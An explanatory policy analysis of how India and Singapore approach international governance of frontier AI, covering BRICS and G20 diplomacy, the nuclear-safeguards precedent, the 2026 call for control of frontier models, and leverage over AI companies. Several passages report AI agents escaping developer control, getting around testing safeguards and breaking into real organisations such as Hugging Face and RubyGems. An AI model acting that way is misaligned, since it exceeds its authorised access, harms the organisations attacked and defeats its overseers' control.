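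Tejas Bharadwaj of Carnegie India suggested that Switzerland start discussions on a scientific institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would independently audit AI models for countries that can't afford to do it themselves. He also thought that the leading AI countries had little interest in a global watchdog. He was writing in April, before the Hugging Face incident, and several governments have since called for stronger controls.

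As a simpler first step, Switzerland could ask every company that signed in Seoul or New Delhi to report by June on what it has done, then publish the answers side by side. This would need no treaty, and a company that had done nothing would have to explain why to the governments it made the promise to.

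## What does India argue for in the UN, the G20 and BRICS?

India argues that developing countries should help write the rules for AI, that every country may build its own models, that access and training should come before restrictions, and that the UN is the proper forum. Its diplomats have said much less about how governments should stop a dangerous model. One reason is probably India's long dispute over nuclear technology, which left them suspicious of controls that a few powerful countries design for everyone else.

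### The four claims

India was complaining about who writes international rules before it became interested in AI. In September 2023 its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly that "it is still a few nations who shape the agenda", according to ThePrint's *‘Few nations set agenda…can’t go on indefinitely & unchallenged,’ Jaishankar tells UN*. He was talking about world politics in general. On 22 September 2026 he chaired a meeting of developing countries in New York, where he listed AI among his subjects and said that the Global South was "in the back row of decision-making", according to Prokerala's *EAM Jaishankar calls for strengthening Global South solidarity to face crises* (2026).

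Four days later he told the General Assembly that India believes in "the right of each nation, to shape its eco-system", including by developing its own models (NDTV's *Every Nation Has Right To Shape Its AI Ecosystem*). This position applies India's general policy of strategic autonomy to AI. Jaishankar had put that policy more bluntly a year earlier, when he said that "Bharat", the Hindi name for India, "will always maintain its freedom of choice" (Deccan Herald's *Bharat will always maintain its freedom of choice*).

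A right to build models is easy to accept for the speech and healthcare systems that Indian start-ups are working on, but much harder to accept for a model that could escape its developer's control, because the damage would reach other countries. Jaishankar's formula sets no limit for that case. India has no such model today, so a rule that applied only above a high capability threshold would affect it little for now, but its diplomats are presumably thinking about the companies India hopes to have in ten years.

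India made the claim about access and training most clearly in Geneva, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, said that for the Global South to take part meaningfully, "we must first close the glaring capacity gaps" (*India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026)). He has a point, but closing those gaps will take years, and frontier developers release new models every few months. If governments took "first" literally and waited, they would start on the gravest risks far too late.

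In September, Jaishankar proposed that developing countries share the AI tools and frameworks they build, according to ETV Bharat's *EAM Jaishankar Calls For 'Greater Cooperation' Among Global South Countries* (2026). They could share tests and incident procedures as well as farming apps, so access and safety do not have to conflict.

Singh called the UN the world's foremost platform for reaching consensus, IANS reported. He also described the Dialogue as "a deciding forum", which overstates its powers, because governments discuss AI there but cannot make binding decisions. India also has doubts about the UN, and told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the organisation was "in a state of crisis", according to a text on the website of the High Commission of India in Maputo.

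These positions are consistent if by "the UN" India means forums open to every country, such as the General Assembly, rather than the Security Council. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, while the Security Council has five permanent members with a veto, a group India has campaigned for decades to join. If the Council took charge of frontier AI, the United States and China could block any decision about their own companies, and India would usually not have a seat. India therefore has good reason to prefer the universal forums, although they move slowly and cannot compel anyone. The American government has already refused to let the UN govern AI, so a country that insists on the UN may have to wait for the United States to change its position.

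### Digital public infrastructure and the G20

India chaired the G20 from December 2022 to November 2023. Jaishankar (2023) recalled in *Opening Remarks by EAM, Dr. S. Jaishankar at the Foreign Ministers’ Session-I* that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had promised to consult "our fellow travelers from the Global South, whose voice often goes unheard". India began these consultations in January 2023 with an online summit attended by 125 countries. That September, the G20 admitted the African Union as a full member at its New Delhi summit. This is the best evidence that India can get the representation it demands, because the African Union has 55 members and only South Africa had a seat before.

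India's main technical idea that year was digital public infrastructure, shared digital systems on which both governments and companies can build services. India's version has three main layers. Aadhaar, a biometric identity number, lets people prove who they are. The Unified Payments Interface moves money between accounts at different banks. A third layer lets people share their records with others, such as lenders. A farmer can use an identity number to open a bank account, receive a subsidy in it and then use the payment history to apply for a loan. No single company owns all the systems involved.

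G20 leaders welcomed a voluntary framework for such systems and India's plan for an online library of them. In a short passage on AI, they favoured innovation while taking account of risks. They did not address frontier models, although Britain's summit at Bletchley Park was two months away.

The idea has outlasted most summit proposals. In September 2026 BRICS leaders noted a proposal for their own library of digital public infrastructure, along with pilot projects, according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). The idea also explains why Indian officials tend to think the state should provide the costly foundations for AI, such as computing and data, and let others build on them. This approach works for spreading AI, but it is a poor guide to controlling frontier models that foreign companies own.

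Modi has sometimes gone further than his diplomats. At the BRICS summit in July 2025, he asked for global standards to verify whether digital content is authentic (PM India's *PM's statement during the BRICS session*). At the G20 summit in Johannesburg that November, he proposed a global compact on AI with effective human oversight, safety by design, transparency and a ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Safety by design could cover how companies build and test frontier models. But three months later India hosted a summit whose declaration left out the word "safety", so the proposal had little visible effect on India's diplomacy.

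### A year in charge of the Global Partnership on AI

India also works through smaller groups such as the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Fifteen founding members, including India, Singapore, the United States and the EU, started GPAI in June 2020 to support research on responsible AI. China is not a member. India hosted GPAI's ministerial meeting in New Delhi in December 2023 and was its lead chair in 2024.

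At the New Delhi meeting, members agreed that GPAI should recruit more low- and middle-income countries and added farming to its themes. Both were Indian priorities. Their list of concerns included disinformation, unemployment and threats to privacy and human rights, but not loss of control.

The largest change during India's year as chair of GPAI came in July 2024, when GPAI agreed to combine its work with the OECD's and all OECD countries became members of the new partnership. Membership rose from 28 countries and the EU to 44 countries and the EU, but most of the new members were European. The merger gave GPAI a stronger secretariat, which it needed. But India is not in the OECD, and the merger made GPAI look more like the rich countries' clubs that India complains about.

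### What BRICS leaders agreed in New Delhi

India chaired BRICS in 2026, and the leaders of its 11 members adopted a declaration on 12 September. On AI, they called for international cooperation to widen access while ensuring "safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability", and to mitigate potential risks, Mint reported. They did not specify the risks in that passage or assign anyone a task.

They also committed to implementing a longer statement from July 2025, when Brazil was chair. BRICS leaders used it to make nearly all of India's arguments. They said the UN should be at the centre of AI governance, backed each country's right to set its own rules and build its own capacity, and asked for easier access to AI technology and "critical components", which presumably include chips. The guidelines apply only to non-military AI.

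The safety provisions of the 2025 statement are mostly about misuse. The leaders wanted developers to design systems so that people can detect and prevent fraud, cyberattacks and data manipulation, and they wanted humans to keep ultimate authority. They called on governments to address both immediate and long-term risks, but according to their own national policies. They also wanted independent audits to catch bias, but did not propose them for dangerous abilities.

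One paragraph is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The leaders called for a prudent approach to it, but they feared that a few companies or countries would control AGI and make everyone else dependent on them. That fear is reasonable, but it is different from the fear that people will lose control of AGI itself. Sharing AGI more widely would reduce dependence but could make loss of control more likely, because more developers would each have to contain it.

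The leaders also wanted to avoid fragmentation of global AI governance "at all costs". Within about a year, China had launched WAICO. Russia and Brazil were among its founders, but India was not a member. In New Delhi, BRICS leaders praised both India's AI summit and China's conference in Shanghai, according to The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026). Praising both was tactful, but it did not settle which country's projects the group would support.

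The declaration's most useful provisions for an AI emergency may be those on cybersecurity. The leaders supported closer contact between national cyber response teams. For the financial sector, they backed annual exercises and acknowledged the work of an existing channel for sharing security information. When an AI agent breaks into a bank, its staff will probably treat the break-in as an ordinary hack at first, so these contacts could carry the first warning between India, Brazil and China. They would be more useful if members agreed to say whether they suspected an AI agent.

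#### The missed warning

Two days after the declaration, the Indian newspaper The Pioneer published a sharp criticism of it. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, MK (2026) argued that the leaders had discussed how to adopt AI while the people building it were warning that development had become reckless. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed him.

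The leaders had evidence as well as warnings. The Hugging Face incident had happened two months before the declaration. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The day before the declaration, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, two months before they reached Hugging Face.

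MK wanted India to propose a temporary pause that outsiders could verify. Independent evaluators would work inside frontier companies, with access to their training systems and incident reports. Governments would agree on capability thresholds that trigger more testing or a halt, and review the arrangement on a fixed date. India would pair the pause with shared computing and models in local languages, to stop it from preserving the American and Chinese lead. MK also accused India of claiming leadership it had not exercised.

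BRICS probably could not have brought about a pause. Most leading frontier developers are American, so a BRICS demand would not have bound them directly. China could have restrained its own companies, but it had little reason to do so alone, and Xi Jinping used the summit to propose cooperation on open-source AI instead. Every member also had to agree to the text. MK's criticism is stronger when applied to smaller steps. The leaders could have named the summer's incidents, or promised to warn one another about the next one, without slowing anyone's research.

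Xi's proposal also shows a problem with putting access first. Open models are the cheapest way for a poor country to get good AI, but they are also the hardest to control. The 2025 statement supports open-source development partly because outsiders can inspect the models, which is a real benefit.

In New York later that month, Jaishankar warned the General Assembly that misuse of AI was "sharpening bias, and diluting mutual respect". He also stressed the need to deal with AI's consequences and emerging risks, according to Jagran's Hindi newspaper report *जयशंकर की वैश्विक मंच से अपील* (2026). Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) reported his remarks of 22 September alongside the Finnish–Norwegian call, which India did not join. Jaishankar himself emphasised including the Global South.

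### The nuclear precedent

India has long been wary of technology controls. In 1956 it was one of 12 countries that negotiated the draft statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. The checks, called safeguards, consist of inspections and accounting for nuclear material. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's nuclear programme, objected that poor countries would have to accept inspectors in return for the agency's help, while powers that needed no help would avoid inspection. The statute kept safeguards, and India got a seat on the agency's board, which it has held ever since.

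The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, turned the difference Bhabha had complained about into law. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals but made a loose promise to negotiate disarmament. Every other member had to give up nuclear weapons and open its nuclear facilities to inspection. India called this discriminatory and still refuses to sign.

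India then tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by forming a group to restrict nuclear exports, and India spent decades largely cut off from foreign reactors and fuel. Indians tend to remember this as technology denial, while many people in the supplier countries remember it as proof that a peaceful programme can feed a military one. Both accounts are largely true, which makes this an awkward precedent for AI.

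The dispute ended in a deal with the United States, in which India offered 14 of its 22 power reactors for inspection. Some of the 14 had been built with foreign help and were already subject to inspection. In 2008 the IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement as part of the deal, and the suppliers then exempted India from their main restriction. India kept its weapons, and eight reactors stayed outside inspection.

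So India does not object to inspection on principle. It accepted inspectors as part of a deal that gave it fuel and technology and did not require it to disarm. But the deal made an exception for India and left the treaty's two classes of country in place. Developing countries that had given up nuclear weapons decades earlier could reasonably ask what they had gained by following the rules.

#### Does the comparison fit AI?

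People draw different conclusions from the nuclear comparison. The former Indian ambassador to China, writing in The Indian Express, used it to warn that leading powers could turn risk reduction into discriminatory controls. In October, Vaishnaw, the technology minister, cited agreement on nuclear power as an example countries should follow. Balakrishnan, in Singapore, looks to the IAEA mainly for its ability to verify.

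| | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | Mostly governments | Mostly private companies |
| What inspectors could check | Uranium and plutonium, which they can weigh and seal | Chips, training runs and tests; anyone can copy a finished model |
| Civilian uses | Mainly electricity, medicine and research | Almost every industry |
| Danger to other countries | Deliberate attack or a reactor accident | Misuse, or a system that acts against its developer's wishes |

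The ambassador's fear is partly justified, because a few countries lead in AI and could cite safety as a reason to deny others the chips and models they need. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, but Indian officials had seen how quickly such a limit could appear. Being denied AI would also hurt more than being denied nuclear technology did, because AI has many more ordinary uses.

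The comparison is much weaker on who would face the limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted countries without nuclear weapons and let the five nuclear powers keep theirs. A rule on testing or pausing the most capable models would at first apply almost entirely to American and Chinese companies. India would give up nothing it has now and would gain some protection from those companies' accidents. The rule would become discriminatory if it let today's leaders keep their models but stopped later developers from building the same thing. Negotiators could avoid that by applying one threshold to all developers, regardless of their nationality or when they build their models.

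Autonomy is also less useful against the risk of humans losing control of AI. India responded to nuclear inequality by building its own weapons, which it believes deter attack. An Indian frontier model would not deter an AI agent that had escaped human control, and could itself escape. On this risk, India's interests are closer to those of other countries without frontier developers than its nuclear history suggests.

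### Do other developing countries accept India as their voice?

Many developing countries are glad that India convenes them. At India's 2025 meeting of Global South countries, the Maldivian foreign minister said India was "aptly placed to lead" and thanked it for "amplifying our voice" (Khaleel, 2025, *High-Level Meeting of Like-Minded Global South Countries*). His praise carries some weight because the Maldivian president won office in 2023 promising to remove Indian troops. But it may also be courtesy, since India lends the Maldives money. Somalia thanked India for a similar invitation, and its minister used the meeting to raise climate change, food insecurity, conflict and debt (Somalia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Somali FM Participates in Global South High-Level Meeting in New York*).

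Thirty of the 33 Latin American and Caribbean states in the regional group CELAC met Jaishankar in September 2026, a record turnout for that forum, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNGA, India Intensifies Its Global South Outreach* (2026). India also met Caribbean and Pacific states separately and worked with African countries on reforming the Security Council. Ruchita Beri of the Vivekananda International Foundation, an Indian think tank, told the outlet that developing countries work in different groups, so India meets each on its own terms. This is sensible diplomacy, but states that attend a meeting about trade or UN seats have not thereby authorised India to negotiate on AI for them.

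On AI, other governments mostly speak for themselves. Malaysia's foreign minister told the General Assembly that the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions. Laos asked for local technical capacity, and Saudi Arabia promoted its own network of training centres, according to Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). Much of this resembles India's position, which suggests that India expresses a widely shared view, but it doesn't show that anyone has asked India to lead.

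India also has rivals for the role. Brazil made much the same case as BRICS chair in 2025, when its summit produced the AI statement that India's declaration later adopted, as D'Auria reported for BRICS Brasil. *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026) gives the whole group, including China and Russia, a "pivotal role" in voicing the Global South's concerns. China takes over the BRICS chair in 2027, according to Global Times' *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). China can also offer developing countries membership of WAICO, which nearly as many African countries helped found as endorsed the declaration from India's AI summit.

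Jaishankar has described India as "a voice of the Global South", which is more accurate than "the voice" would be. India is best at demanding seats for countries that lack them, but it less obviously represents them on frontier risk, where their interests can differ from its own. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, told the General Assembly that poorly governed AI could expose critical systems, and that national laws alone could not regulate a technology that crosses every border. Belize has about 400,000 people and will not build a frontier model, so the safety of other countries' models matters far more to it than the right to build its own.

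## Why did Singapore sign the 2026 call for control of frontier AI at its launch, and India not?

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because AI's risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation. India has published no reason for not signing. Its ministers and officials spoke about AI risk several times around the launch, but none of their reported remarks was about the call. Judging by its other statements, India probably saw little to gain from endorsing other governments' text when it cared more about spreading AI than about restraining frontier developers.

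### What the signatories asked for

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the call on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Støre said they were responding to worries among people at AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). In the official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders also pointed to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems, as in the Hugging Face incident.

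They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. In practice, a developer might give an outside team a new model weeks before release, along with a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. But in a case like the Hugging Face incident, testing before deployment would help only if "deployment" includes a company's own use of a model, and if someone also checks how the company contains the model during the test.

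The leaders asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also wanted every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. A signatory such as Kenya could then get a reliable judgement of a new model without building its own testing institute.

Their most ambitious request was for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared it to the IAEA, Anews reported, but the wording is looser than that comparison suggests. The institution could "enable" verification by publishing methods, without inspecting any companies, and governments that agree to explore creating it could still decide not to.

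The call is not binding. It creates no UN agency, defines no thresholds and sets up no global testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. It also doesn't propose slowing AI development, although the heads of several AI companies had just called for that.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the worldwide agreement the leaders wanted would take years, while companies carried on as before. He said the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, and making developers liable. He is probably right about the timescale. UN experts on cybersecurity first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, according to *AI global governance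 needs China to sign on*, an Indian Express article by a defence and technology adviser. But EU and US enforcement would leave Singapore and India depending on other governments' decisions, so they would still have reason to want an international arrangement.

### Who has signed

Twenty-two leaders endorsed the call at its launch: the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders from 20 countries, including two from Finland. Eleven of the countries are European, and the rest include Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Türkiye. Asian signatories included Singapore, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, although The Straits Times described Singapore as the only Asian country involved. Singapore was the only signatory from Southeast Asia, and there were none from South Asia or Latin America.

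In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission on the list of signatories that the Dutch government published the next day. The total had reached 28 countries by about 1 October, according to The Indian Express. India had not signed by then, and by early December there was still no public evidence that it had. The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan did not sign at the launch either, so India's absence was not unusual for a large power.

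Some governments have since gone further. On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Neither Singapore nor India was listed as a signatory that day.

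Singapore's absence is a little surprising, because the Paris signatories saw a role for the international network of AI safety institutes, whose testing work Singapore co-leads. But 15 of the call's original 20 countries were also absent, so Singapore's absence is weak evidence that it has lost interest.

### Singapore's reasons

Wong explained his decision in a Facebook post on 22 September, The Straits Times reported. He wrote that Singapore wants to use AI to benefit its people but must also guard against the risks as it becomes more powerful. He argued that because those risks cross borders, "effective safeguards will require international cooperation". He also wanted governments to keep finding practical ways to build common ground and involve more countries.

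These are good reasons, but the same risks cross India's borders, so they don't explain why the two countries chose differently. Singapore's earlier work probably explains more. Its joint tests, scientific meetings and foreign minister's UN diplomacy already covered most of the call's proposals, so signing took little new thinking. Singapore also has almost no chance of restraining an American developer by itself, so it gains a lot if many governments try together.

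### Does the call fit Singapore's own rules?

On 21 September, Wong endorsed mandatory testing and sufficient access for evaluators. Two weeks later, Josephine Teo defended Singapore's choice not to make access to frontier models compulsory. These positions look inconsistent.

The wording may partly explain why Singapore signed. The leaders asked companies to develop protocols that include mandatory testing, but did not explicitly ask governments to pass testing laws. A company could comply by adopting an internal rule against releasing untested models, and Singapore could support that without changing its own law. But this is a weak reading of "mandatory", because a company in a hurry could waive its own rule.

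A more convincing explanation is that Singapore would accept a duty shared by many countries but doesn't want to impose one alone. Teo worries that companies would cooperate less, which is a serious risk for a market of about six million people. The risk would be much smaller if 28 countries, including Germany, Canada and Australia, made the same demand, because few companies would give up all those customers.

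Teo did not make this argument, and its obvious weakness is that every signatory could wait for the others. Singapore could show that it is serious by promising to require independent evaluation once a certain number of other signatories do. It could also start at home with high-risk uses of AI, since Teo said the government was already studying a requirement for independently verifiable evidence that such uses are safe. Until it does something like this, Singapore will require less of companies at home than it called for in New York.

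### What Indian officials said

The closest thing to an Indian response came on 21 September, when unnamed sources in India's IT ministry told the Press Trust of India that "there is no reason we should pause any of our research", because India is not at the frontier. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) carried the story more than three hours before Finland published the text of the call. The sources were answering a question about slowing AI down, but the signatories did not request a slowdown.

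The sources also said they were concerned about safety. Organisations in India must already report cyber incidents, including those in which AI agents go beyond their tasks, and the ministry was tightening the rules on how quickly they must report and what the reports must include.

The ministry's argument partly makes sense, since pausing work on an Indian speech model would not stop an American company's agent from escaping. But it doesn't count against the call and may support signing, because a country with no frontier models would bear very little of the direct cost of testing them.

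At his meeting of developing countries on 22 September, the day after the launch, Jaishankar said that AI must not create new divides and repeated his demand that the Global South have a say in decisions (Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar urges Global South*). The signatories had partly addressed the first concern by calling for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. They had done less to address the second, because they did not say who would run the proposed institution.

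Jaishankar was more specific about danger at a session on AI and maritime security that he chaired with Greece's foreign minister that week. He warned that AI could help attackers find weaknesses in ships, communication networks and undersea infrastructure, according to IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026). Greater autonomy at sea also leaves people less time to decide and makes it harder to establish who is responsible. He wanted more transparency, confidence-building and technical cooperation. His concerns were mostly about how states and attackers use AI, rather than about AI escaping its developers' control, but they show India was willing to discuss security risks at the UN.

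Reacting to the September talks between the United States and China, Sudeep Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission said on 7 October that the two countries should not set AI safety rules alone. He wanted India and other countries to take part, and he cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for proper guardrails, Ayush reported. His complaint is hard to apply to the Finnish–Norwegian initiative, which included neither power and was open to India.

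On substance, India and Singapore are closer than their different decisions suggest.

| Request in the call | Singapore's position | India's position |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing and independent evaluation | Mostly voluntary at home; studying stronger requirements for high-risk uses | Mostly voluntary at home; testing standards under discussion |
| Shared incident reporting | Proposed an international pilot in October | Tightening domestic rules on reporting cyber incidents |
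| An international institution | Foreign minister open to a body with some of the IAEA's functions | Technology minister wants common principles, as for nuclear power |

### Why India may have stayed out

#### Development priorities

Most analysts begin their explanation with India's government, which clearly wants to spread AI quickly. Ravi Venkatesan, who founded an Indian research institute, said in CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’* that for most of India's workers "the risk is too little diffusion, not too much". He argued that restraint at home would only hold back Indian firms, since foreign companies could still sell AI to Indians. India's technology services industry earned about $315 billion in the 2026 financial year, and its foreign clients already expect faster work at lower cost because of AI.

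India is also seeking closer ties with the companies that build frontier models. On 3 December, the day Anthropic announced an applied AI lab in India, Jaishankar discussed "trusted partnerships" with the company's head of global affairs, according to EdexLive's *Jaishankar meets Anthropic global affairs chief in Delhi*.

All this shows India's priorities, but it is weak evidence of why India did not sign the call. Venkatesan was discussing a slowdown. Testing a frontier model in California would not stop an Indian clinic from using AI. Kenya and South Africa also have large development needs, and both signed. One possible reason India did not sign is that testing could delay Indian firms' access to new American models, but no Indian official has publicly given this reason.

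#### Strategic autonomy

An international institution that sets standards and enables verification could one day limit each nation's right to develop its own models. Jaishankar defended that right at the General Assembly five days after the launch. India has reason to worry about such limits because of its nuclear history and because the US government restricted access to some of Anthropic's advanced models in 2026. In June, Seth (2026) reported in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* that, according to the Indian government, the US had promised India continued access to AI.

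Hindustan Times' *The true meaning of sovereign AI power* explained the fear. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. If those two countries dominate safety standard-setting, other countries might have to meet those standards to get access to American or Chinese technology.

This explanation fits India's public statements, but we can only infer that this fear decided the matter. The call only asks states to explore an institution, and India could have influenced its design more easily as a signatory. India has also been willing to join groups led by others, such as the American-led Pax Silica in February.

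#### Ties with Washington

India may not have signed because it didn't want to annoy the United States, which rejects global governance of AI. The two governments are close on AI. In February they signed a declaration promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

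But several other US partners signed the call. On 15 November, nine countries joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration, a Pax Silica agreement on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI (Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026)). Of the nine, Australia, Singapore and the UAE had signed the call at its launch, while India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar and Britain had not.

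So a country close to Washington could still sign the call, and signing did not exclude it from the American group. India might still have felt more exposed to American pressure than Singapore did, because of its trade disputes or need for American chips, but there is no public evidence that such pressure affected its decision.

#### Doubts about the club

India could have seen the launch list as another case of a few countries writing the rules, since more than half of the countries on it are European. The adviser writing in The Indian Express warned that a system without China would become a "Western club" and encourage China to build a rival.

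This argument has some merit, but South Africa and the UAE signed, and both belong to BRICS with India. India's signature would also have made the group much more representative, since India has more people than all 20 launch countries combined. Jaishankar's demand for a seat shows that representation matters to India, but not that he thought this group was unrepresentative. He may have objected more to joining an initiative that others had already designed.

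Of the explanations for India not signing, autonomy and representation best fit its own statements. Development priorities explain why the call was not urgent for India, and American pressure has the least support. There may also be more ordinary reasons, such as Finland and Norway not approaching India early enough or India's ministries not agreeing on an answer. The government was still deciding how to regulate AI at home, and may not have wanted to endorse mandatory testing abroad first.

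#### The case for joining now

Some Indian commentators think India should take part. A lawyer writing in The Indian Express argued that India has a direct interest in safeguards because it uses frontier models widely without building them, and that its demand for a say in the rules is a reason to support the initiative. The defence and technology adviser thinks India should join any open framework but make its support for oversight conditional on fair access to computing and models.

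That condition would address most of the concerns Jaishankar raised, and India could state it publicly when it signed. Signing has probably also become politically easier since September. Vaishnaw argued in October for human control of AI and common principles among countries, so he would find little in the call to object to, except perhaps the proposed institution, which India would only be agreeing to explore.

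## What leverage do two countries without frontier AI companies have?

India and Singapore can probably win concessions that require little of AI companies, such as an earlier warning about an incident or a safety test that the company mostly does already. They are much less likely to change American policy. India's main asset is its very large number of users, though few of them pay. Singapore's is that AI companies want offices, partners and computing power there. But both countries depend on American models and chips, and in June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two of the best models for 18 days.

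### India's users and paying customers

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that more people use ChatGPT in India than in the United States (NDTV Profit, *What Makes India ChatGPT's Biggest Market?*). OpenAI (2026) counted more than 100 million weekly users in India in February. Its managing director there later said that the number had doubled since January but gave no new total (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*). If the January figure was close to February's, India now has roughly 200 million weekly users. That would be about a sixth of the 1.2 billion people that one of OpenAI's executives said the company reaches each week (Abrar, 2026, *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji*).

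India accounted for 16% of the world's generative AI app downloads in 2025 but less than 1% of in-app revenue, according to Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026). The revenue figure understates India's value to AI companies. OpenAI was offering some of its more powerful models free there, according to Business Today's *Davos WEF 2026* (2026), and business customers mostly don't pay through an app. An Indian investor told Mathur (2026), in *OpenAI's India test*, that AI companies' revenues from Indian businesses were "not insubstantial". Anthropic's annualised revenue from India doubled between October 2025 and June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

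The government could use this market by threatening to block a service or delay a new model. The company would lose some revenue immediately, but it would probably worry more about losing future customers and the usage data that shows what people want from AI. The threat would work best against one company that broke a rule its competitors followed, because its users could switch to a competitor within days. Threatening all the American developers at once would work least well, since much of the harm would fall on Indian students and small businesses. And because each user brings in so little money, a company might refuse a demand that was expensive to meet.

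### India's engineers and data centres

Nearly half of Indians' use of Claude is for computing and mathematics, according to Anthropic, and OpenAI has offices in Mumbai, Bengaluru and Delhi. A company that had a dispute with the Indian government could find it harder to recruit, or developers might build on a competitor's models instead. But the government doesn't control India's engineers. The best can move to California, and banning engineers from working for American laboratories would mostly hurt the engineers themselves.

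Their bargaining power may also be shrinking. The American property company Opendoor closed its Indian office in June, affecting about 250 employees, and its chief executive cited teams built around AI as a reason. Opendoor is only one company, but India's technology services industry is exposed to the same change.

Data centres give a government more leverage because a company cannot move one after building it. OpenAI will be the first customer of HyperVault, a data-centre business of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), starting with 100 megawatts and possibly growing to 1 gigawatt. Microsoft has committed $17.5 billion to AI infrastructure in India from 2026 to 2029, according to WrittenlyHub's *Sam Altman* (2026). The Indian government could require the operators of such sites to keep logs, report incidents or cut off a dangerous customer.

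This power covers only what runs in India, not a model that a company trains in Texas. Investors also know they will be stuck once they have built, so if India used its power harshly against one site, the next company would build in the Gulf or Malaysia. India would do better to write safety conditions into permits before construction starts, when they burden both sides less.

### What companies want from Singapore

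#### Data centres

Singapore had more than 70 data centres with about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, when the government announced plans for at least 300 megawatts more. Because land and electricity are scarce, the government stopped approving new sites from 2019 to 2022 and has rationed capacity since. Rationing lets the government choose companies partly by what they offer in return for capacity.

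Singapore is very good at reusing water, which data centres need for cooling and much of Southeast Asia lacks. Kenneth Tiong, an opposition MP and a director of a company that builds AI applications, wants to use this advantage to secure access to frontier models. He would offer large cloud companies good terms for building in the region in exchange for contractual guarantees of access, according to The Online Citizen's *Kenneth Tiong warns ESR omits critical frontier AI access risk facing Singapore* (2026). His proposal draws on Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects access to tighten because of security fears, scarce computing power and eventually American strategy.

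The June cut-off came a month after Tiong published this. It confirmed his warning but exposed a weakness in his remedy, because a contract with an American company can't override an order from the American government. If Singapore uses a concession to get access, it can't also exchange it for safety testing or incident reports. And a company that dislikes the terms can build across the border in Johor, where land is cheaper.

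#### Chips, capital and offices

According to the government, Singapore makes about a tenth of the world's chips and a fifth of its chipmaking equipment. Stopping those exports would hurt American and Chinese companies, but it would hurt Singapore far more by destroying its reputation as a reliable supplier. It is hard to imagine the government doing this in a dispute over AI safety.

Investment is easier to use as leverage, but weaker. GIC, one of Singapore's state investors, helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion fundraising in February 2026. An investor that size can ask hard questions about safety before it invests, but as a minority shareholder it can't order a safety test. Anthropic can also raise money elsewhere. By June its valuation was almost a trillion dollars and bankers thought a stock market listing could raise $30–60 billion, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising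 global concerns* (2026). If GIC pressed too hard, someone else would buy the shares, and other companies might treat Singapore's funds as tools of its foreign policy.

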